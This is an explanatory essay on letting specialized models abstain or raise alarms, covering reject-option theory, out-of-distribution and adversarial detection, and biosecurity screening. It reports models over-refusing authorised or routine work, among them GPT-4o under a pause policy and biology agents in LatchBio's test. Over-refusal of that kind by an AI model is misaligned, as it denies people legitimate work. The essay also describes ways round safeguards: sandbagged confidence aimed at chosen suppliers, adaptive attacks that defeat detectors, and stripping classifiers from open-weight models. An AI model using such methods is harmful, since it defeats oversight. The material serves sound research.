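# Should specialized AI models be able to abstain or raise alarms on suspicious inputs?

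## Specialized models in automated pipelines and the case for letting them decline

A specialized model is an AI model built or deployed for one narrow task, with a fixed kind of input and output. For example, a fraud model takes the details of a payment and returns a score, and a radiology model takes a scan and returns a finding. A chatbot can reply that a question makes no sense, but most specialized models have no way to signal doubt about an input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes it as a drawback of ordinary machine learning that the model returns a prediction for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data.

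Most specialized models work inside an automated pipeline, where one program's output becomes the next one's input, so a model's warning has an effect only if a later step acts on it. In Radar, the fraud-prevention system of the payments company Stripe, machine learning assigns each payment a risk level, and rules then determine what happens to the payment. According to Stripe's *Rules reference*, rules that allow a payment take priority over rules that block one, and rules that send a payment for review come last. If a merchant has written a rule allowing every payment under $10, a $9 payment goes through whatever its risk level.

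Many of these pipelines run with no human in the loop, meaning that nobody reviews a case before the decision takes effect, though people may still read the logs a week later or answer complaints. British law makes a similar distinction for decisions about individuals. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to a note for employers from the legal publisher Chambers, meaningful involvement requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The British data-protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement this inconsistently. A review queue doesn't guarantee that a person reviews the case before the decision takes effect, since payments in review have typically already gone through,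 according to Stripe's *Review payments*.

### Answering, abstaining and warning

A model abstains when it declines to answer a particular input. Hendrickx and colleagues represent a model with this option as a function $m$ that combines a predictor $h$ with a rejector. For an input $x$, $m(x)$ equals $h(x)$ if the rejector accepts the prediction, and the empty symbol $\emptyset$ if it does not. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats rejection as one more label, so an invoice model would choose between "approve", "block" and "no answer". A common rule is to abstain when the model's highest class probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves more inputs unanswered but, if the probabilities are reasonably accurate, makes the remaining answers more reliable.

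An alarm is a message to a recipient, human or machine, that something is wrong. It does not replace the answer. Whether the model answers and whether it warns are independent choices, which gives four possible behaviours:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | The model approves the invoice and sends nothing else. | The model approves the invoice and notifies the fraud team. |
| **No answer** | The model returns an empty field. | The model returns an empty field and notifies the fraud team. |

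Stripe's "review" action combines an answer with an alarm by charging the customer and also putting the payment in a queue for someone to examine. The sample record in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* has one field showing that the card network approved the payment, and separate fields showing an elevated risk level, a score of 68 and a place in the manual review queue.

An abstention without an alarm is easy to overlook. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a paper on AI agents that operate software tools, points out that a justified pause and a crash look identical from outside unless the system records the reason. When a model in a pipeline abstains, the next program still has to handle the field left empty. It might retry, pay the invoice anyway or hold it, and whatever it does is called the fallback. One possible fallback is escalation, which means passing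 the case to a person or system with more information or authority.

### Ten frauds in 100,000 invoices

Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a day. A model approves or blocks each one, and the company's software immediately pays the approved ones. If ten of the invoices are fraudulent, the base rate of fraud, meaning its frequency among all inputs, is 0.01%.

Real payment fraud is about as rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank gives 17.06 million fraudulent card payments out of 111.05 billion in 2024, a rate of 0.015%. The rate was 0.002% for credit transfers, which are closer to paying an invoice. The average fraudulent transfer was worth €2,155, so ten frauds of that size a day would total €21,550.

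At such a base rate, accuracy is nearly useless as a measure. A program that approved every invoice would be right 99.99% of the time and would stop no fraud at all. Now take a silent model that does some work: it blocks 100 invoices, six of them fraudulent, and lets the other four frauds through. A second version uses the same scores but abstains on the 150 invoices closest to the cut-off. The figures are invented, but they fit together:

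| | Silent version | Abstaining version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 100 (6 fraudulent) | 20 (3 fraudulent) |
| Approved | 99,900 (4 fraudulent) | 99,830 (2 fraudulent) |
| No answer | 0 | 150 (5 fraudulent) |
| Coverage | 100% | 99.85% |
| Wrong answers | 98 | 19 |
| Selective risk | 0.098% | 0.019% |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, gives the general form. Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the model answers input $x$ and 0 when it abstains, and let $\ell$ be the loss from answering $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. Then

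$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

The table counts every error as a loss of 1. A company should probably give more weight to paying a fraudulent bill than to blocking a legitimate one, because when all errors count equally, the program that approves everything (ten errors) scores better than both versions.

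A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among invoices that a calibrated model gives a 3% fraud score, about three in a hundred are fraudulent. If 0.01% of a day's invoices were fraudulent, a model that gave every invoice a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help choose which invoices to leave unanswered. Rabanser also proves that a recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order cannot correct errors in how the model ranks its cases, and abstention depends on that ranking.

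### Five premises for the option

The case for letting a specialized model abstain or warn rests on five premises.

1. *Some inputs are better left unanswered.* Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons why a prediction may be unsafe. The input may be ambiguous: a forged invoice can match a genuine one in every field the model receives, and more training data of the same kind will not separate them. Or the input may be novel, far from anything in the training data. Rabanser's examples include a tumour that could be benign or malignant and a self-driving car in dense fog. How bad an error has to be before silence is preferable depends on what each one costs.

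2. *The model, or a check beside it, can recognize these inputs.* Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three designs. A separate filter can inspect each invoice before the model receives it. A dependent check can read the model's score and withhold the uncertain answers. In an integrated design, "no answer" is one of the model's own outputs, and training shapes it together with the rest. The separate filter is the simplest to add to an existing model, but it often rejects the wrong inputs because it has no access to the model's mistakes.

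3. *What happens next is better than a forced answer.* In the invoice example, everything depends on the 150 invoices without an answer. If the fallback pays them, the company pays seven frauds instead of four. If the fallback blocks them, it stops eight frauds instead of six, but it also holds up 162 honest invoices instead of 94. With a good reviewer the result can be much better than either. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested abstention on 15 datasets, one of them a set of 284,807 card transactions. They set the cost of a missed case at 10, a false positive at 1 and a review at 0.5. Abstention then cut the average cost per case from 0.510, the figure for a cost-tuned threshold, to 0.313. The reviewers were hypothetical, and the saving lasted only while their assumed error rate stayed below 18%. Where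 nobody reviews cases, something else has to supply that benefit.

4. *Training can produce the behaviour without overuse.* A model can abstain when an answer was warranted (over-abstention) or answer when it was not (under-abstention). Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that benchmarks which score only completed tasks encourage under-abstention, since a lucky guess earns credit and a pause earns none. Their own tests show how far a correction can overshoot. In simulated office and server work, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 19 of 24 tasks that the user had explicitly authorised. After the researchers added a written policy on when to pause, it carried out one. Three other models became more willing to do authorised work under the same policy. These were general-purpose models following a prompt, so the numbers do not transfer to a trained fraud model, though the danger may.

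5. *Outsiders can check that the option is used as intended.* Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to report artificially low confidence for chosen groups while its overall accuracy stays high. A company that wanted to be rid of a supplier could have its model abstain on that supplier's invoices and put the delays down to caution. The supplier, or an auditor, needs some way of telling this apart from real uncertainty.

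### The case for silent models

An invoice model that cannot abstain will approve or block every invoice within a known time, so the program that handles its output needs only two branches. If the model can abstain, the program needs a third branch. Because that branch rarely runs, its faults are likely to stay hidden until many unusual invoices arrive together.

A silent model is also simpler to test. A team runs labelled invoices through it and counts the wrong approvals and wrong blocks. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that once a model can abstain, accuracy on the answered inputs is no longer enough, because the model can raise it by answering only the easiest cases. The team also has to measure whether the model rejected the right inputs and compare results across different rejection rates. When the predictor and rejector are trained together, changing the rejection rate can mean retraining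 the whole model. The test data must also include the kinds of input the model should reject, and a team is least likely to have examples of the novel ones.

A model that cannot abstain or raise alarms leaves no queue of unresolved cases. The method with the lowest average cost in Singh and colleagues' main comparison abstained on 71.9% of cases, which would be 71,900 a day for the invoice company. The share may be different for invoices, because most of their datasets involve events far more common than invoice fraud. But the method's reported average cost, 0.021 per case, is possible only if reviews cost almost nothing. If the model abstains on 1,050 invoices a day and staff can clear 1,000, even that small gap adds 50 invoices to the backlog every day. Deadlines make backlogs worse. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, models alerts that expire. If no analyst reaches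 a flagged payment within the hold window, the payment settles anyway and the flag has only delayed it.

Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to abstain. Someone who learns which features trigger abstention can submit hundreds of odd invoices to overwhelm the fallback, or make a rival's invoices look odd. The abuse by operators that Rabanser describes also depends on this ability. A model that can't abstain can still make wrong or biased decisions, but a supplier can dispute a wrong decision to block an invoice more easily than a claim that the model was unsure.

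Defenders of silent models would have the model do one job and leave the checking to other parts of the pipeline. One component confirms that the invoice is complete, another compares the bank account with the supplier's record, and a third caps the amount. These checks can use information that the model never receives, and a team can change them without retraining anything. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a security-alert pipeline that divides the work in roughly this way. A policy outside the model sends any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and lets the model close the others only if its confidence is 0.9 or more. Without the policy, one pipeline built on Google's Gemini 4 kept 43% of the attacks, and another with a smaller model kept 33%. The example is imperfect because the policy uses the model's confidence, which a strictly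 silent model would not report.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment gives cleaner evidence for the same division. They moved the check from GPT-4o's instructions into code that intercepts each action before it runs, and had a separate model judge whether the user had given permission. GPT-4o then carried out 22 of the 24 authorised tasks, up from one when the policy was in its instructions, and the share of hazardous scenarios blocked rose from 83.3% to 90%.

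## What makes an input suspicious, and what a narrow model can detect

An experienced clerk might question an invoice for several unrelated reasons, and a check that catches one kind of problem can miss the others. Four kinds of suspicious input matter for a specialized model.

An ambiguous input fits more than one answer. For example, a supplier might send two invoices for €480 in the same week, with no field showing whether the second is a duplicate or a bill for another delivery.

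An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is unlike the training data, but it may still be legitimate. For example, if the company buys a ship, a model whose training examples stopped at €50,000 might receive an invoice for €4 million.

A manipulated input is one that somebody has altered to get a particular answer. For example, a fraudster might reword a forged invoice until the model scores it as genuine. Researchers usually call such inputs adversarial examples and mostly study them in photographs, where the changes can be too small for a person to notice.

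Finally, an input can look ordinary and serve a harmful purpose. For example, a manager might pay a bribe through a consultant's invoice. The consultant is a registered supplier and the amount matches an existing contract, so every field is accurate, but no field records the reason for the payment.

### Three ways to score an input

To decline or warn, the software needs a number that separates suspicious inputs from ordinary ones. Most classifiers already produce one. For each class $k$, the invoice model computes a raw score $f_k(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

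$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

If a model gives "honest" 52% and "fraudulent" 48%, it is close to guessing. A common rule is to abstain when the highest probability falls below a threshold, which a company can derive from what errors and abstentions cost it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the whole family of such scores, but describes the highest probability as still highly competitive with more sophisticated ones.

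Distance from the training data is another signal. Just before its final step, a neural network condenses the input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. Real networks typically use hundreds of numbers, but suppose the invoice model uses two, so that each invoice is a point on a plane. Honest training invoices cluster around (0, 0) and fraudulent ones around (6, 0). Both clusters have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

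The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cluster, in units of the cluster's own spread. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied it to neural networks by taking the distance to the closest class:

$$d(z)^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the input, $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the clusters spread in each direction. In the example,

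$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the ship invoice lands at (−2, 8). Its squared distance is $(-2)^2/4 + 8^2 = 65$ from the honest centre and $(-8)^2/4 + 8^2 = 80$ from the fraudulent centre. We use the smaller value, so the distance is $\sqrt{65}$, or about 8.1. If the honest cluster is Gaussian (bell-shaped), only about 1% of honest invoices have a distance greater than 3 from its centre.

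Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction, and honest invoices vary twice as much along the first axis as along the second. The points (−4, 0) and (0, 4) are therefore at Mahalanobis distances of 2 and 4, although both are four units from the centre of the honest invoices in straight-line distance.

Suppose the model's final step gives "fraudulent" a logit that exceeds the logit for "honest" by $1.5z_1 - 4.5$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate. The table gives both scores for one invented invoice of each kind. The forgery and the bribe lie among the honest invoices because the forger has successfully imitated an honest invoice and the bribe's paperwork is in order.

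| Invoice | Position | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible duplicate (ambiguous) | (3, 0) | 50% | 1.5 |
| Ship (unfamiliar) | (−2, 8) | 99.9% honest | 8.1 |
| Reworded forgery (manipulated) | (0.5, 0.5) | 97.7% honest | 0.6 |
| Bribe (harmful purpose) | (−0.5, 0) | 99.5% honest | 0.25 |

A threshold on probability would catch only the possible duplicate, and a threshold on distance would catch only the ship, so a company that used both would still pay the forgery and the bribe.

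The Mahalanobis score also assumes that each class forms a single group, because the method fits one Gaussian to each class, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. But honest invoices may form two separate groups, such as monthly rents and one-off purchases. Suppose six honest training invoices lie at (−5, 0), (−5, 1), (−4, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) and (5, −1), so their average is (0, 0). A new invoice at (0, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most typical score possible, although no training invoice is near it.

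A nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training example. With $k = 3$, the invoice at (0, 0) scores 5, while an ordinary one at (−5, 0.5) scores about 1.1. However, the system has to store and search the representations of its training data. Any fault in the representation also affects both distance scores. If the network maps a strange invoice to the same point as an ordinary one, no distance score can tell them apart.

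### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that confidence like the model's 99.9% on the ship is normal for ReLU networks, a very common type. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between two logits grows linearly with the multiplier, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%.

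For example, suppose the two logits are equal at €50,000, and each further €10,000 adds 1 to the logit for "honest". An invoice for €70,000 then gets an 88% probability of being honest, one for €150,000 gets 99.995%, and one for €4 million gets effectively 100%. No training invoice supports these numbers, which all come from extending a straight line.

The theorem covers almost every direction away from the origin and needs only a mild condition on the network's weights, but it also needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, and an invoice team can set a similar limit by capping the amount field. Where the theorem does apply, Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option based on the classifier's output will not catch these inputs, because the output itself is wrong.

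Other designs and training methods make networks less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In a radial basis function network, which computes its output from distances to the training examples, the probabilities become almost equal far from the data. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on images of noise, which lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far enough from the training data. The proof doesn't cover closer inputs, such as a strange invoice for €300, so the network may still give a confident answer there.

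### What confidence and distance measure

A classifier learns whatever features separate its training classes, and its training doesn't require it to represent anything else. Li and colleagues imagine showing a picture of an airplane to a model that distinguishes cats from dogs. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the model may label it with high confidence. They conclude that the common detectors measure the wrong things. A probability score measures whether the model is unsure which known class to assign, and a distance score measures whether the input's representation is unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

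Their experiments support this. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and its representations of the two overlapped.

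Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger image models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. With scores based on the logits, this threshold also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. The results were worse for a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, but the same kind of threshold accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

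Detectors can also flag familiar inputs by mistake, because familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Models are rightly unsure about these photographs, and probability scores separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

This second kind of error matters less to someone building an abstaining model than Li and colleagues' argument suggests. They want to detect unfamiliar inputs, so for them flagging a multi-label photograph is a false detection. But a company that wants fewer wrong payments may want its model to abstain on a possible duplicate, even if the problem is familiar. Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs are more serious, because those inputs go undetected.

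One partial remedy is to add a class for "anything else", which works when its examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. An invoice company could collect odd documents for such a class, but they would mainly protect it against similar oddities.

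Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the model to be unsure about a large set of examples from outside its task. It improved detection on most of the tests involving new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones. That would make it a poor choice for a company whose suppliers often change their invoice layouts, since the model should simply read the new layouts correctly.

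Another popular method measures disagreement among several models, but the disagreement shrinks as the models train on more familiar data. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection got worse as the training set grew for this reason. Larger models improve detection slowly, but even the largest vision model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, represented some unfamiliar images in a way that no distance score could separate from familiar ones.

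Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate how common each input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues object that being rare is not the same as being foreign. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is foreign depends on how likely it is among foreign inputs relative to all inputs, and familiar inputs alone are not enough to estimate that ratio. In one test, they made a model of this kind fit the familiar data less well, and its detection improved.

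These results are mostly about photographs, and a model that reads a dozen invoice fields might do better or worse. The argument about representations still applies, since an invoice classifier also learns only what separates the classes in its training data.

### What can be learned without examples

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could avoid these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, worked out when that is possible in principle. In their setting, the algorithm trains only on familiar, labelled data. At test time it receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it must classify the former and recognize the latter. The problem counts as learnable if some algorithm $A$ gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the number of training examples $n$ grows:

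$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

$S$ is the training sample, $R_D$ is the average loss on the test mixture $D$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers the algorithm can choose from. The bound must hold for every mixture in some agreed set, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

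If the set contains every possible mixture, no algorithm succeeds, because old and new sources can produce the same kinds of input. For example, a certain type of invoice could come from an old supplier or from a new source. The training data are the same whether or not the new source exists, but the best response differs, so no algorithm can be right in both cases.

Fang and colleagues show that, even when overlap is ruled out, the basic type of neural network with fully connected layers can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. An invoice made up of a few drop-down menus would meet that condition. Any file of limited size would too, strictly speaking, but there are so many possible files that the guarantee is of little use for a realistic training set. They also find more favourable cases, including images whose subject and style both differ clearly from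 the training data. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different settings need different ones.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that this theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. A uniform guarantee requires one sample size that suffices in every case. The paper studies a weaker, non-uniform guarantee, which roughly means that harder cases may need more data. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker guarantee. However, a company can't use a non-uniform guarantee to determine in advance whether it has collected enough data.

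A company also has today's invoices, which Fang and colleagues leave out. Nobody knows yet which ones are fraudulent, but their contents show how they differ from last year's. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows how to use such unlabelled data. The method considers every classifier in a given family that fits all the training labels. These classifiers may disagree on some of today's invoices, and any of them could be the correct one, so the method chooses where to abstain by minimising the worst-case loss across them. Abstaining wherever two of them disagree would not work, because it could mean abstaining on every invoice even when the invoices have not changed.

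Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $\alpha$. With $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test examples, the expected loss per case is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d \lg 3n}{n}.$$

The total variation distance $|P-Q|_{TV}$ measures how much the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$ differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and lg is the base-2 logarithm. The first term is essentially the penalty for abstaining on whatever is new, and the second is the usual penalty for learning from limited data.

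Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, a tenth of today's invoices are of a new type, $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.0036, or 0.0136 per invoice. The second term alone would allow about 364 wrong answers a day in a company that receives ten fraudulent invoices a day. Reducing that number below ten would take about 4.8 million labelled invoices and as many unlabelled ones, even for a family with $d = 10$, which is very simple by the standards of neural networks. The bound describes the worst case, so a real system could do much better.

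Kalai and Kanade also assume that one fixed rule in the family gives the correct answer for every invoice, old or new. The possible duplicate breaks this assumption, because invoices with identical fields can have different correct answers. Manipulated invoices don't necessarily break it. If an adversary rewrites some of the test invoices and the rule still gives their correct answers, the same kind of bound holds, but its first term becomes $\alpha$ times the share of test invoices rewritten.

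### Detecting manipulation

Detectors of manipulated inputs have a poor record in practice, and Tramèr (2021) gives a reason in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Tramèr proves that detecting tampering is nearly equivalent to working out the right answer despite it, even though detection seems easier.

Say that the forger can change a limited number of fields, and that these changes do not alter the correct answer. A detector is robust to four changes if it answers the original invoice correctly and, for every version with up to four changed fields, either answers correctly or rejects it. From such a detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust to two changes:

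1. Run the detector on the invoice. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the invoice, search all versions that differ from it in at most two fields until the detector accepts one, and use the answer for that version.

The search always finds an invoice that the detector accepts, because the original is accepted and is at most two changes away. Any invoice it finds is at most two changes from the altered invoice, and so at most four from the original. Within that range the detector never gives a wrong answer. In general, robust detection at distance $\epsilon$ gives robust classification at distance $\epsilon/2$, with no more errors. A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a robust detector.

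For a deep network, the search would take far too long for the resulting classifier to be usable. But building it requires no extra training data, and Tramèr cites growing evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A paper that claims excellent detection therefore also implicitly claims a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

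The theorem does not prove that detection is impossible. It also assumes that the changes leave the correct answer the same, which is reasonable for faint noise in a photograph. It applies to a forger who rewords the description on an invoice, but not to one who changes the account number, because that change makes a genuine invoice fraudulent. The separate check against the supplier's record can still catch the changed number, because the forger cannot edit that record.

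Recent experiments support this. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several image detectors, including ones based on the highest class probability and the Mahalanobis distance. The attacker knew each detector's rule and designed inputs to satisfy it, and the detectors accepted almost all of them. A second network trained on such attacks did much better but still accepted more than half of the manipulated inputs in the main tests. All the thresholds were set to reject about one clean image in twenty, which would already mean thousands of false alarms a day at the invoice company.

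### Ordinary inputs with a harmful purpose

Better detection of strange or altered inputs does not help with the bribe, because the invoice is neither. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, makes the same point about chatbots, where some requests are harmless or dangerous depending on who is asking and why. A system that examines only the content has to refuse some legitimate users, help some malicious ones, or both. Users can explain themselves in the request, but they can also lie. Wybitul proposes that providers verify identities or professional certificates before answering certain categories of question.

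Scientists use protein design models to propose new proteins for medicines and research, but the same abilities could help someone cause harm. Most of these models give no warning about suspicious inputs. *ProtGPT2 is Not Biosecure by Default* tried more than 200 types of input, including computer code and malformed strings, on ProtGPT2, which generates protein sequences. The model accepted all of them. A simple format check would have stopped the code, so this result reflects the lack of any check more than the difficulty of building one. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* found that models for designing binders, which are proteins that attach to another protein, had no way to refuse and treated benign and hazardous specifications alike.

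The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed a check for binder design tools. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested screening either what users submit or what the tools produce, then rejecting risky cases or sending them for review. *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, by Yassif, Teran and Palmer, describes the method NTI released in 2026, which screens what users submit.

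A user of a binder design tool submits a target, the existing protein that the designed protein should attach to. NTI's method screens this target rather than trying to interpret the new design. The design may resemble nothing in nature, so comparing its sequence with a list of dangerous ones could easily miss it. The target is usually a known protein, so experts can list the targets that deserve closer review.

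The method compares a submitted target with the list using the internal representation of a protein language model, a network trained on protein sequences. This representation captures something of a protein's structure and function as well as its sequence. The method is related to the distance scores for invoices, but it treats closeness to a listed target as suspicious, rather than distance from the training data.

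Yassif and colleagues call their screen a very early version and a proof of principle. They don't report how many dangerous targets it misses or how many legitimate projects it flags, and they say the database of targets needs more work. The screen covers only binder design. It detects whether a target is sensitive, not whether the user's purpose is harmful, and a medical researcher may have good reason to study the same protein. Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the screen with programmes that give vetted users wider access, much as Wybitul recommends.

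Screening the sequences a model generates, as well as its prompts, would give a second chance to catch a problem. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends checking both for hazardous function, in addition to similarity to known threats. But developers typically release specialized biological models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Either check works only while it stays attached to the model, and users can often remove a safety classifier from their own copy. AISI tested a different safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and found it effective and selective but not necessarily durable if users trained the model further.

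### How well general-purpose models judge biology requests

More evidence exists on refusals by general-purpose models, which receive requests in words and can reason about them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, using tasks written by 14 experts. Sixty-one tasks were routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 were "red-team" tasks, fictional projects that resembled real research but concealed a hazard. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 prompts. Experts judged 144 prompts harmless, 249 too dangerous to answer for anyone, and 149 suitable only for verified researchers.

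| Test | Refusals of legitimate requests | Refusals of dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| LatchBio | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |
| SecureBio | 0% to 25% | Under 10% to almost 100% |

In LatchBio's test, nearly every configuration refused routine work more often than concealed hazards. The two refusal rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations. LatchBio attributes both results to surface wording. Routine tasks contained words like "pathogen", while the red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs. The higher refusal rate on routine work is stronger evidence than the correlation, which would also appear if some configurations were simply stricter than others. A system with any real ability to recognize the hazards should have refused them more often than routine work.

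Many of the refusals came from a filter that the model's provider runs on incoming requests. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4% after reasoning. When LatchBio asked models to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the 46 red-team tasks, up from 13%, which is a gain of at most three tasks.

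SecureBio's results look much better, and the design of the prompts probably explains a good part of the difference. Its dangerous prompts ask for dangerous information, whereas LatchBio's red-team tasks disguise dangerous work as normal research. Almost every model in SecureBio's test answered almost every harmless prompt, and the harmless prompts that models refused were mostly close to the boundary with dangerous ones. During three months of testing, refusals of dangerous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, with no increase in refusals of harmless prompts, while two other companies' models became less cautious. SecureBio concludes that developers can improve safety without refusing more legitimate work.

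These percentages don't apply to a protein design tool, which has no written request to examine. Still, a chatbot has more information than a binder model that receives only a sequence. If the chatbot often misses hazards hidden in a full project description, a narrow model is unlikely to recognize them from its input alone.

### Harm spread over several steps

Sometimes no single input contains enough information to reveal the harm. Suppose someone deposits the proceeds of a crime in a bank as several ordinary-looking sums. A model that scores each deposit separately has no basis for abstaining, even if it is perfectly calibrated and detects every unfamiliar input. The pattern is visible only in the combined record, so the bank needs another component that receives the account's history and possibly information from other banks.

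## When abstaining is better than answering

Abstaining has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if answering would probably be worse. C.-K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs the invoice company $500, an abstention costs $20, and a right answer costs nothing.

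Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that $k$ is the right answer for invoice $x$. The expected cost of answering $k$ is 500 times the chance that $k$ is wrong, so the cheapest answer is the most probable one. The company should abstain when even that answer costs more than abstaining:

$$500\,\bigl(1-\max_k \eta_k(x)\bigr) > 20, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-\max_k \eta_k(x) > \frac{20}{500} = 0.04.$$

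The model should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 4%. No other rule has a lower expected cost, because this one picks the cheapest option for each invoice.

With only two possible answers, the model approves an invoice if the probability of fraud is below 4%, blocks it if the probability is above 96%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model only has to place each invoice in one of these ranges, so it doesn't matter whether the probability is 97% or 99.9%. If abstaining cost $250 or more, the model would never abstain, because the more probable of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

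The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose paying a fraudulent invoice costs $2,000, blocking an honest one costs $100, and abstaining costs $20. The model should then approve an invoice when the probability of fraud is below 1%, block it when the probability is above 80%, and abstain in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining depend on the input, so holding up an invoice for medicines could cost more than holding up one for office chairs.

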